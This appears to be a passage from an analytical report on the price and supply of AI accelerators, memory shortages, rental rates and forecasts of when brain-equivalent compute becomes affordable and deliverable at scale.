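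The manufacturing cost is the right starting point for a company deciding whether to design its own chip, but the company also has to recover the cost of design. If the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $28,600, the company needs about 35,000 chips to break even. That is enough for 67 machines of 521 modules each, so designing a chip for just one machine would lose money. A design partner's fee would raise the break-even number.

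A chip made specially for brain models wouldn't be much cheaper to produce, either. The B200 can do far more arithmetic than such a model needs, but leaving out one of its two processor chips would save only about $440, plus a share of the packaging losses, and the memory would cost the same.

A long-range forecaster needs both the selling price and the manufacturing cost. For the next few years, the selling price is the better guide, since NVIDIA expects its margin to stay above 70% until at least January 2028. Over decades, competition could reduce that margin. At a gross margin of 50%, a module that costs $6,400 to make would sell for $12,800, and a buyer would pay $6.7 million for 521 of them. Prices could eventually fall below today's manufacturing cost, because suppliers' profits could shrink too and production could improve.

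However, a falling margin can lower the price only so far. Removing NVIDIA's margin entirely would make a $35,000 module 5.5 times cheaper. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, it would grow by the same factor of 5.5 in a little over four years, although memory capacity per dollar may improve more slowly.

Somala's trend is based on what buyers paid, so it already includes any change in NVIDIA's margin. Forecasters who apply it to the $6,400 manufacturing cost assume that the margin disappears on the first day, which would make the hardware look affordable about four years too early.

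## Which components are scarce and how that has changed prices

Memory is the scarcest part of an AI accelerator in late 2026, and its price has risen the most. Advanced packaging, TSMC's newest processor wafers and data-centre sites with enough electricity are also in short supply. These shortages make brain-equivalent hardware more expensive because they raise what chip designers pay for parts and limit accelerator production, so buyers bid against each other.

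### Why HBM takes capacity from other memory

HBM is a kind of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. Its three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, also produce most of the world's other DRAM. SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026).

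HBM and ordinary DRAM share production lines, and HBM needs far more silicon for the same capacity. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22% of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits:

HBM: 9 ÷ 22 = 0.41

Other DRAM: 91 ÷ 78 = 1.17

Ratio: 1.17 ÷ 0.41 = 2.9

A wafer yields almost three times as much ordinary memory as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An HBM chip is larger than an ordinary chip of the same capacity, partly because it needs room for connections to the chips above and below it. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one failed layer ruins the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving stacking, about 89% of the stacks work.

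TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to reach 30% by the end of 2027. If the total number of wafers stayed fixed, that would leave 10% fewer for all other DRAM.

Memory makers can also shift capacity from HBM to ordinary DRAM. Contract prices for ordinary DRAM change every quarter, while the makers set HBM prices once a year, so HBM missed most of the recent increase. By early 2026 they earned more from a wafer of server memory than from a wafer of HBM. *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of production lines to HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, and making more ordinary DRAM.

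Accelerator designers therefore had to offer much more for their 2027 supply. On 28 October, SK Hynix told investors that it had agreed 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers. It also said that HBM's profitability would move closer to that of ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

### How memory prices rose

HBM buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers in May 2025, when NVIDIA began negotiating its 2026 supply, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). That July, Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 15* (2025) described industry talk of excess HBM inventory.

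TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) puts the rise in server DRAM contract prices at 64% in the second half of 2025 and about 270% in 2026, which together multiply the price by about six.

One cause was NVIDIA's decision to use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in smartphones, in its servers. Counterpoint said in November 2025 that this made NVIDIA about as large a customer as a major phone maker, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026* (2025). AI agents added to demand because much of their work runs on ordinary servers.

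Forecasters predicted the shortage but badly underestimated it. Counterpoint expected server memory prices to double by the end of 2026. In January, analysts on average expected Samsung's ordinary DRAM to cost 116% more in 2026 than in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

Nearly all of DRAM makers' extra revenue has come from higher prices. Worldwide DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up about 4%. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* takes these figures from Counterpoint. They imply that the average price per bit rose 4.5-fold (4.69 ÷ 1.04), to $1.90 per gigabit. The price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose even more, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst,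 2026).

The big increase in HBM prices is expected in 2027. The *Korea Economic Daily* reported in October that a 36 GB stack of HBM4, which cost about $600 in 2026, could cost about $1,300 the next year. Hart, who relays the report, calls this a 121% increase, but the two prices give 117%. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reported in September that TrendForce forecast a 121% increase in the average price of all HBM, partly because expensive HBM4 will make up more of the total.

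Other reports give prices per gigabit or gigabyte. The table converts them to a 36 GB stack, which holds 288 gigabits.

| HBM4 price | Reported | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 price, *Korea Economic Daily* | October 2026 | $2.08 | $600 |
| SK Hynix's price for NVIDIA, Cantor | August 2026 | $4.00 | $1,152 |
| SK Hynix's price for AMD, Cantor | August 2026 | $5.00 | $1,440 |
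| Samsung's quote for 2027 | October 2026 | $4.50–4.90 | $1,296–1,411 |
| 2027 price, *Korea Economic Daily* | October 2026 | $4.51 | $1,300 |
| 2027 range, TrendForce | November 2026 | $3.00–5.50 | $864–1,584 |

The investment bank Cantor collected its figures from people in the industry at a trade show, according to *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). Samsung's figure is an asking price in the "mid-to-high" $4 range, reported in *三星新一代HBM4報價 較現行旗艦晶片高逾2倍* (now財經). TrendForce's range comes from *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026).

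A price of $1,300 is believable, but NVIDIA may pay less because it is the largest customer. Not everyone expects HBM prices to double. In August, Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise.. Samsung Electronics' semiconductor 'double boost'* (2026) gave a forecast of a 44% rise in the average price.

One TrendForce forecast is harder to believe. It expects memory to rise from 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while their total spending grows by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. The amount going to things other than memory would fall from $53 to $48, even though NVIDIA alone expects enough supply to increase its sales by about 70%.

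### When more memory will arrive

Ordering tools, converting production lines and building factories all take years, according to a talk outline by the memory analyst Mike Howard for the industry association SEMI. The last steps of HBM production are quicker to expand. In November SK Hynix was discussing orders for HBM4 packaging and testing equipment, which it plans to have fully running in the first half of 2027, according to *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026). But that equipment is useful only if a factory can supply enough DRAM wafers.

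SK Hynix expects its new M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Herbst reports that Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects other new factories to reach volume production only in late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM output will grow by 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand.

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end vary by several years. SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory maker Team Group, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply to match demand before the second half of 2028. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects supply to remain tight in 2027 despite new capacity.

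SK Hynix and Team Group both profit from high prices, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign long contracts. However, customers have backed their own expectations with deposits, which are part of SK Hynix's long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

Memory prices may stop rising well before the shortage ends. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts rises of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, which compound to 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Under either forecast, someone buying hardware at the end of 2027 would still pay several times the 2025 price for its memory.

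### Accelerators with less memory

Scarcity can also increase the number of accelerators a brain-sized model needs, by reducing the memory on each one. In September, Jensen Huang predicted that NVIDIA would sell twice as many chips in 2027 as in 2026 (이, 2026, *젠슨 황 "엔비디아, 내년 칩 판매 2배" 전망에…삼전·닉스, '차세대 HBM 전환' 빨라지나*). If sales double but NVIDIA's HBM supply grows by only 50–60%, the average chip will have 20–25% less HBM than in 2026.

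NVIDIA has been considering putting less HBM in Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin. It planned to give each accelerator 384 GB in 12-layer stacks, but by August it was also evaluating eight-layer stacks. With the same number of stacks and the same chips in them, Rubin Ultra would have 256 GB, and holding 100 TB would take 391 accelerators instead of 261.

Eight-layer stacks also cost about 10–20% more per gigabyte, because every stack needs a base chip however many layers it has. NVIDIA may accept this to sell more accelerators. Cantor heard that the company preferred eight layers because it wanted to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs, and that it hadn't lost interest in large memories.

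TrendForce also reports that NVIDIA has decided to halve the slower memory in its next Vera Rubin modules. The cheapest way to meet the middle requirement on new hardware was to put a 100 TB model in two Vera Rubin racks, each with up to 54 TB of slower memory. The cut would rule that out, because the two racks would then hold only about 95 TB in total, including HBM.

### Packaging and processor wafers

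TSMC provides most of the advanced packaging for AI accelerators. Its CoWoS capacity was fully allocated until at least mid-2027, according to April 2026 reporting cited by Hart. Expanding that capacity requires specialised equipment and factory space. Accelerators are also getting larger, so each one uses more of it. *Inside the AI Bottleneck*, by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, points out that a chip designer with enough wafers still can't deliver finished hardware without packaging.

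TSMC also makes the most advanced processor wafers, and a new factory for them takes years to build and equip. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis listed TSMC's 3-nanometre process among the industry's shortages. AMD's MI355X accelerator and many phone and PC processors use that process. In August, Bloomberg's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reported that TSMC still couldn't meet the demand for NVIDIA's chips.

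The wafer and packaging shortages have affected component costs less than the memory shortage has. The two processor chips in a B200 cost about $886, so a 50% rise in wafer prices would add about $440. Doubling the price of packaging would add $1,100. But either shortage can stop NVIDIA from making more accelerators, even if it has enough memory.

### Electricity and sites

Data-centre operators need a building, cooling, a grid connection and enough electricity. Where the grid can't supply it, some generate their own with gas turbines, most of which come from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. SemiAnalysis reported that demand for AI had raised the prices of both turbines and rented data-centre space by spring 2026. In August, Ford and King listed labour shortages, tighter financing and local opposition among the problems delaying construction.

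These problems hardly matter to someone who needs only one brain-equivalent machine. Its 521 B200s and their cooling draw about 1.1 megawatts, and an existing data centre may have that much power to spare. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of owning the machine by only 7%.

A large training run, however, could need more electricity than any buyer could get quickly at any price. Training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters in nine months on the 56 million B200s calculated earlier would take about 120 gigawatts, roughly a quarter of average US electricity use.

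### From memory prices to server prices

Ford and King reported on 22 August, citing people familiar with the plans, that some of NVIDIA's largest customers would pay over 15% more for many servers shipped from early 2027. The increase would depend on the chip generation and the amount of memory, they said. Narahari (2026) writes in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* that The Information put the increase at about 17% for GB300 and Vera Rubin systems.

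A 15% increase would raise the price of a Vera Rubin rack from $7.8 million to about $9.0 million. The price of five racks, enough for 100 TB of HBM, would rise from $39 million to about $45 million.

The HBM4 prices in the *Korea Economic Daily* show how such an increase comes about. Each Rubin has eight 36 GB stacks:

8 × ($1,300 − $600) = $5,600 more per accelerator

If a Rubin sells for $55,000 at NVIDIA's usual 75% gross margin, it costs $13,750 to produce. The more expensive memory raises that cost by $5,600, to $19,350. The selling price could rise by less than $5,600, by the same amount or by much more.

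| NVIDIA's choice | Selling price | Increase | New gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb half of the extra cost | $57,800 | $2,800 | 66.5% |
| Pass on exactly the extra cost | $60,600 | $5,600 | 68.1% |
| Raise the price by 15% | $63,250 | $8,250 | 69.4% |
| Keep a 75% margin | $77,400 | $22,400 | 75% |

NVIDIA might absorb part of the cost increase if it has already agreed prices with customers or thinks a higher price would lose too many orders. Raising the price by $5,600 would keep its profit per accelerator the same but lower its margin, which investors may dislike. To keep the margin at 75%, NVIDIA would have to raise the price by four times the cost increase, or $22,400.

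The HBM shortage makes it easier for NVIDIA to impose the larger price increases. Google, Amazon and AMD need HBM too, so their chips also become more expensive to make, and customers have fewer cheap alternatives. If the shortage also limits how many accelerators can be made, NVIDIA could raise its prices even if its own memory costs stayed the same.

The extra HBM cost for a whole Vera Rubin rack is about $400,000, roughly a third of a 15% price increase. The rest of the increase would have to come from other components, including the rack's ordinary memory, or from higher profits for NVIDIA and the companies that assemble the racks. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, assemblers and other server makers raised AI server prices by far more than the cost of the components had risen.

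### Why rents rose on hardware already in use

The price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, although most of those chips had been in data centres for years. Higher memory prices raised rents indirectly, since the chips were already paid for. They made new servers so expensive that some cloud companies delayed or cancelled their plans, just as demand from AI companies was growing. Other cloud companies rushed to buy hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse.

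Rents appear to have stayed high since then. Narahari gives a median advertised on-demand price of $3.38 for an H100 in August, and the index of actual rentals was $2.74 in October. Neither figure is directly comparable with one-year contract prices, so they don't show exactly how much those prices have changed since March.

NVIDIA's next price increase should affect rents less than purchase prices, if rents follow costs. Servers make up about 71% of the hourly cost of owning the 521-accelerator machine over four years, so a 17% increase in their price would raise that hourly cost by 12%. Narahari calculates an increase of 8.5–12% for cloud companies in general. However, owners can raise rents by more than their costs rise when accelerators are scarce. Liu reports in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* (The Information) that many cloud providers have already raised their prices because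 they can't predict what servers will cost.

### The case for falling prices

The H100 has already been through one shortage and recovery. Server makers raised their prices sharply when GPUs were scarce in 2023 and 2024. Then supply caught up, cloud companies with spare H100s competed for customers, and rents fell from 2024 until October 2025, just before demand rose sharply. Many in the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell arrived.

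Memory has a longer history of booms and gluts. Makers respond to high prices by building factories, which often open together years later, when demand may have weakened. Shih says memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived. Counterpoint puts the price of server memory at about $1 per gigabit at its 2018 peak, and says DRAM prices were once 20 to 30 cents. If today's $1.90 fell proportionally, memory would cost 38 to 57 cents per gigabit, about as much as in 2025. The comparison is rough because the $1.90 covers all DRAM, while the 2018 figure covers only server memory.

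Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50% over 2026–28, with the expansion starting to arrive more than six months earlier than previously forecast. It also describes a growing role for Chinese manufacturers and a risk of double ordering, in which customers who fear a shortage order more than they need from several suppliers. The extra orders look like real demand until memory becomes easier to get and customers cancel them. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also identifies a risk of future overcapacity.

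Investors have become more doubtful too. By 28 October SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak, and AI-related shares in general had also fallen. Ganglani attributes this to fears that AI spending would slow because of construction bottlenecks and worries about returns. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korea's exports could be up to $100 billion lower than forecast if large US technology companies cut back. But SK Hynix reported record revenue and profit on 28 October. Shares can fall because investors expect profits to stop growing, even if memory prices don't collapse. The fall in share prices would affect hardware demand more directly if it made raising money harder for AI companies.

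Long-term contracts could slow a fall in prices. Morningstar's *Raising Fair Value Estimates for Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix* estimates that most last three years, with agreed volumes, limits on price changes and guarantees worth about 20% of the contract. Customers may still abandon them in a severe glut. Many would be better off leaving if they could buy memory elsewhere for half the contract price and would lose only the guarantee. Even so, Counterpoint doesn't expect memory prices to begin a gradual decline for at least a year and a half.

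Cheaper memory alone would lower accelerator prices only slightly. If HBM4 fell from $1,300 to $600 a stack and NVIDIA passed on exactly what it saved, a $60,600 Rubin would become 9% cheaper. Prices would fall much further if accelerators became plentiful and NVIDIA had to accept a lower margin.

Rents could fall further. An owner who has already bought 521 B200s spends about $0.41 per accelerator-hour on electricity and staff, compared with a full ownership cost of about $3. In a glut, renting out each accelerator for $1 an hour would lose less money than leaving it idle.

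## Estimating when the compute could be bought and delivered

A large company can already afford the roughly $40 million of servers for the 521-accelerator machine, and could probably have one running during 2027. Someone with $1 million to spend would have to wait roughly 9 to 21 years for the price to fall far enough. Building a million such machines, one for each of a million copies with separate memories, would take about 52 years at today's output, or about seven if output keeps growing quickly.

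### When a buyer can afford it

If price-performance grows by a steady fraction g each year, the time until a machine's price falls to a given budget is:

t = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(1 + g)

At 30% a year, $40 million falls to $1 million in ln(40) ÷ ln(1.3) = 14.1 years.

If prices first rise by 15% a year for two years, the servers will then cost $52.9 million, and their price will take another 15.1 years to fall to $1 million, or 17.1 years in total. The rise delays the purchase by about three years, two while prices climb and about one while they fall back to their starting level. Such a rise is plausible, since NVIDIA plans increases of about that size for early 2027.

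The 30% looks low beside the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. This price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Three years with one big change of chip generation is a short record, but NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

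Memory has become cheaper more slowly, and memory capacity determines how large this machine must be. A V100 with 16 GB cost $10,000 in 2018, or $625 per gigabyte. A B200 at $35,000 costs $182 per gigabyte. Gigabytes per dollar therefore rose 3.4-fold in about seven years, or 19% a year.

| Annual growth in price-performance | Years from $40 million to $1 million | With two years of 15% rises first |
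|---|---|---|
| 19% (memory capacity, 2018–2025) | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| 30% | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| 49% (arithmetic, 2023–2025) | 9.3 | 12.0 |

So 30% is a reasonable middle assumption for a machine that mostly needs memory and a cautious one for a machine that mostly needs arithmetic.

Prices in 2026 were less favorable than any of these rates would predict. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025, and it would have missed many of the increases even if it continued into 2026, because it gives most chips a single price throughout their time on sale. At 2026 prices, a Vera Rubin rack provides about 23% more 16-bit arithmetic per dollar than a B200 server. But each gigabyte of its HBM costs about $376, compared with $241 in a GB300 rack. Rents for existing hardware also rose sharply.

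The estimated date can depend more on the assumed budget than on how fast compute per dollar grows. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, reasoned that a computer that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth around $1 million. Hans Moravec thought machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. If compute per dollar grows 30% a year, a thousandfold difference in budget shifts the date by 26 years.

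### How earlier forecasts turned out

Grace collected several forecasts of this kind and priced them all at about $10⁻¹³ an hour for each FLOP/s. The last column of the table reprices them for late 2026, using the market rent of $9.52 an hour for a B200 at peak speed. The purchase price instead assumes $75,000 per accelerator in a server.

| Forecast | Speed needed | Predicted date | Cost in late 2026 |
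|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1997 | 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | $1,000 to buy, around 2020 | $0.13 an hour |
| Kurzweil's requirement, priced by Grace | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $100 an hour, around 2019 | $42 an hour |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, simple neurons | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $1 million to buy, 2019 or 2042 | $33 million to buy |
| Grace, same requirement | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $100 an hour, 2027 | $4,200 an hour |
| Grace, detailed electrical model | 10²² FLOP/s | $100 an hour, 2043 | $42 million an hour |
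| Grace, cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ FLOP/s | $100 an hour, 2055 | $42 billion an hour |

Grace's forecast overestimated how fast computing would get cheaper. She expected it to become ten times cheaper every four years, or about 800 times cheaper by now, but it became only about 24 times cheaper. That is a 32% annual improvement in computing per dollar. The 2015 price was probably for a more precise number format, so even this overstates the newer chips' improvement. The shortage explains part of the error. At January's rent of about $5 an hour, the improvement since 2015 was 42% a year, still well below the 78% that Grace assumed. By 2019, AI Impacts' own figures, as Epoch AI lists them, already suggested a slower trend, with a tenfold improvement taking 7.7 or 14.7 years.

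At today's rental prices, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s costs more than $100 an hour. It would fall to that price in about 2041 if compute per dollar grows 30% a year, or about 2036 if it grows 49%. The compute for the most demanding model would fall to $100 an hour in about 2103 at the slower rate, or 2077 at the faster one.

Sandberg and Bostrom hedged by extrapolating two price trends to estimate when a machine would cost $1 million. The supercomputer trend gave 2019, which was far too early. The trend for ordinary computers gave 2042, which still looks about right, because a price of $33 million would fall to $1 million by about 2040 if it dropped 30% a year.

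Moravec's price forecast was more accurate than Grace's. A single high-end gaming card from 2023 exceeds the speed he said was needed. But he lost confidence in his date, and by 2009 he allowed another 20 or 30 years because he thought costs were falling more slowly.

Moravec's forecast failed because having enough hardware didn't produce the ability he expected. By Grace's figures, his requirement cost only $3 an hour in 2015, and she remarked that if he was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. If prices declined steadily, Kurzweil's requirement fell below $100 an hour in about 2023, and that alone didn't produce a human-level machine either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise criticizes newer forecasts for assuming, without demonstrating, that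 brain-equivalent compute leads to general intelligence.

These calculations also covered only the cost of running a system, not training it. A frontier training run in 2026 takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have cost $2.8 billion at Grace's 2015 price, even if every chip ran at full speed. So although a machine with Moravec's speed could be rented for a few dollars at most in 2015, hardware would have been a serious obstacle to training today's models.

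The remaining input, the compute needed to match the brain, has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Estimates still range over many powers of ten, and price trends cannot narrow that range.

### From an order to a running machine

A buyer with enough money may still have to wait for chips, because NVIDIA can't fill every order at once. It decides how to divide its output among customers, which the industry calls allocation. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang watches this closely.

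The largest buyers have increased their share of the world's AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA's decisions explain only part of this increase, because Google and Amazon make some of their own chips. Leading AI developers have also increased their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

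Access to finance is one reason. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis' finding that contracts of up to five years absorbed almost all the new capacity of 2026, because the big AI labs and cloud companies could raise money more easily than others. Martin's *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA's supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year, and argues that NVIDIA adds to the shortage by financing influential customers. At Vera Rubin rack prices, $100 billion would buy nearly a million accelerators.

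NVIDIA reserves production capacity by paying suppliers early. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of packaging, testing, optical parts and substrates (the small boards that chip modules sit on). The extra capacity arrives from 2027 through 2028.

For a new order, the wait in late November depended on the product. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, gives these figures, which come from Taiwan's *Commercial Times*:

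| Product | Lead time | Arrival if ordered on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack | 14–26 weeks | early March to late May 2027 |
| B300 | 26–40 weeks | late May to early September 2027 |

Most orders from the previous two quarters will also arrive in the second or third quarter of 2027. Someone who wants 100 TB of HBM should therefore look first at five GB300 racks, which could arrive months sooner than B300 servers.

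The chips also need somewhere to go:

start date = later of (chips arrive, site has power) + time to install and test

If chips arrive in 40 weeks but a new building takes two years, the hardware sits in a warehouse for more than a year and loses value. The owner of a single machine can usually avoid this by renting space in an existing data centre.

For large fleets, the main constraint is data-centre construction, which is speeding up. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and forecasts that more than 50 gigawatts will open in 2027, about as much as the world had built through 2024. Forty campuses in an advanced stage of construction account for more than 24 gigawatts due in 2027, and several hundred smaller sites are also well advanced, so the investor Brad Gerstner's estimate of about 25 gigawatts looks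 too low unless delays are severe. The analysts, whose firm sells this data, think memory and processor chips may replace data centres as the main constraint in 2027–28.

The wait for a grid connection depends on how much spare power there is near the site. Compute Forecast's *Why Neo Clouds Are Buying Substations Before They Buy GPUs* (2026) describes smaller cloud companies securing substations before they order chips. Securing the substation first makes sense if getting power takes longer than a 40-week chip delivery.

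### Why renting can be faster

A renter can use hardware that someone else ordered earlier. In early December, customers could reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027, according to 凤凰网. That would be enough for about 55 machines of five racks each, and they would be available at least a month before a newly ordered rack is likely to arrive.

Renters pay for getting compute quickly, and pay even more for shorter contracts. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the cloud company IREN gets over $20 million a year per megawatt on recent three-year contracts, which is between Cape Fear's figures for five-year and short-term contracts.

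Rental contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply. An NVIDIA programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts. New US export rules have also freed up about 300 megawatts previously rented to overseas customers.

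Some customers have more compute than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who think AI start-ups committed to too much hardware. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

Elon Musk replied that rents for large clusters with fast networks are still rising steeply, and that only groups of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs without such networks have become cheaper. His company rents out large clusters, so he benefits if customers believe this. If he is right, a 521-accelerator machine is small enough to get the lower price, but a brain simulation needs a fast network, which still costs more.

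Rents can fall while buyers wait 40 weeks for delivery because rents partly reflect how much hardware customers expect to be available next year. The delivery queue consists of orders they have already placed. If next year's supply turns out to be too large, some customers will cancel and the queue will shorten.

### Enough hardware for a million copies

One brain-equivalent machine would use a tiny share of the world's accelerator production, but a million might need many times what the industry makes in a year, so a forecaster needs to know annual production. NVIDIA's data-centre sales were about $108 billion in the October quarter. At $69,000 per accelerator, the price in a GB300 rack, that is roughly 1.6 million accelerators, or 6.3 million a year at that rate. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, or 3.2 million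 a year at that rate. Adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei brings the total to about 10 million accelerators a year.

A different source gives a similar answer. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts NVIDIA's output in the last quarter of 2025 at the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s in computing power, or 65.5% of the main designers' total. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the main designers' combined output was equivalent to about 2 million B200s that quarter, or 8 million a year. Output has grown since then. All these figures are rough, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that delivered chips may take more time to come online.

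At 10 million accelerators a year, the 521 for one machine are less than half an hour's output. If every accelerator went to brain-equivalent machines and output stayed constant, a million copies would take:

521 each: 521 million ÷ 10 million a year = 52 years

12.5 each: 12.5 million ÷ 10 million a year = 15 months

1 each: 1 million ÷ 10 million a year = 5 weeks

At 5 million a year, roughly NVIDIA's Blackwell output in 2025, each of these would take twice as long.

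Constant output is a pessimistic assumption. If T₀ is the time at constant output and production grows by a fraction g each year, the time becomes:

T = ln(1 + T₀ × ln(1 + g)) ÷ ln(1 + g)

The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Much of that growth comes from faster chips rather than more chips. For example, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose 65% in one quarter, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. HBM output is a better guide for a machine limited by memory, and TrendForce expects it to grow by 50–60% in 2027. The table assumes 55% growth, or 25% if the shortage is prolonged.

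| Accelerators per copy | Constant output | 25% growth a year | 55% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2.2 (copies share weights) | 11 weeks | 11 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 12.5 | 15 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| 521 | 52 years | 11 years | 7 years |

A shortage that cut growth from 55% to 25% would delay a million copies with separate memories by about four years. It would cause almost no delay if the copies could share weights, because they would then need only about 2.2 million accelerators.

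Other buyers would want most of the output. At constant output, a buyer who got a tenth of world production would need about a year to get one accelerator for each of a million copies, instead of the five weeks it would take with all of world production.

### Slower compute growth and AI timelines

Researchers have also estimated how a lasting slowdown in computing would affect AI progress in general. They often measure that progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

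Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that time horizons grow in proportion to computing. In their model, an AI system's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these assumptions give:

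future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to come after growth slows. The forecast also assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so several more years of price rises like those of 2026 would lengthen the delay.

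Their evidence for the model is limited. They compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because the models in each family use the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, but the line levelled off for the largest models. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or about 95% after correcting for each model's amount of training data. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

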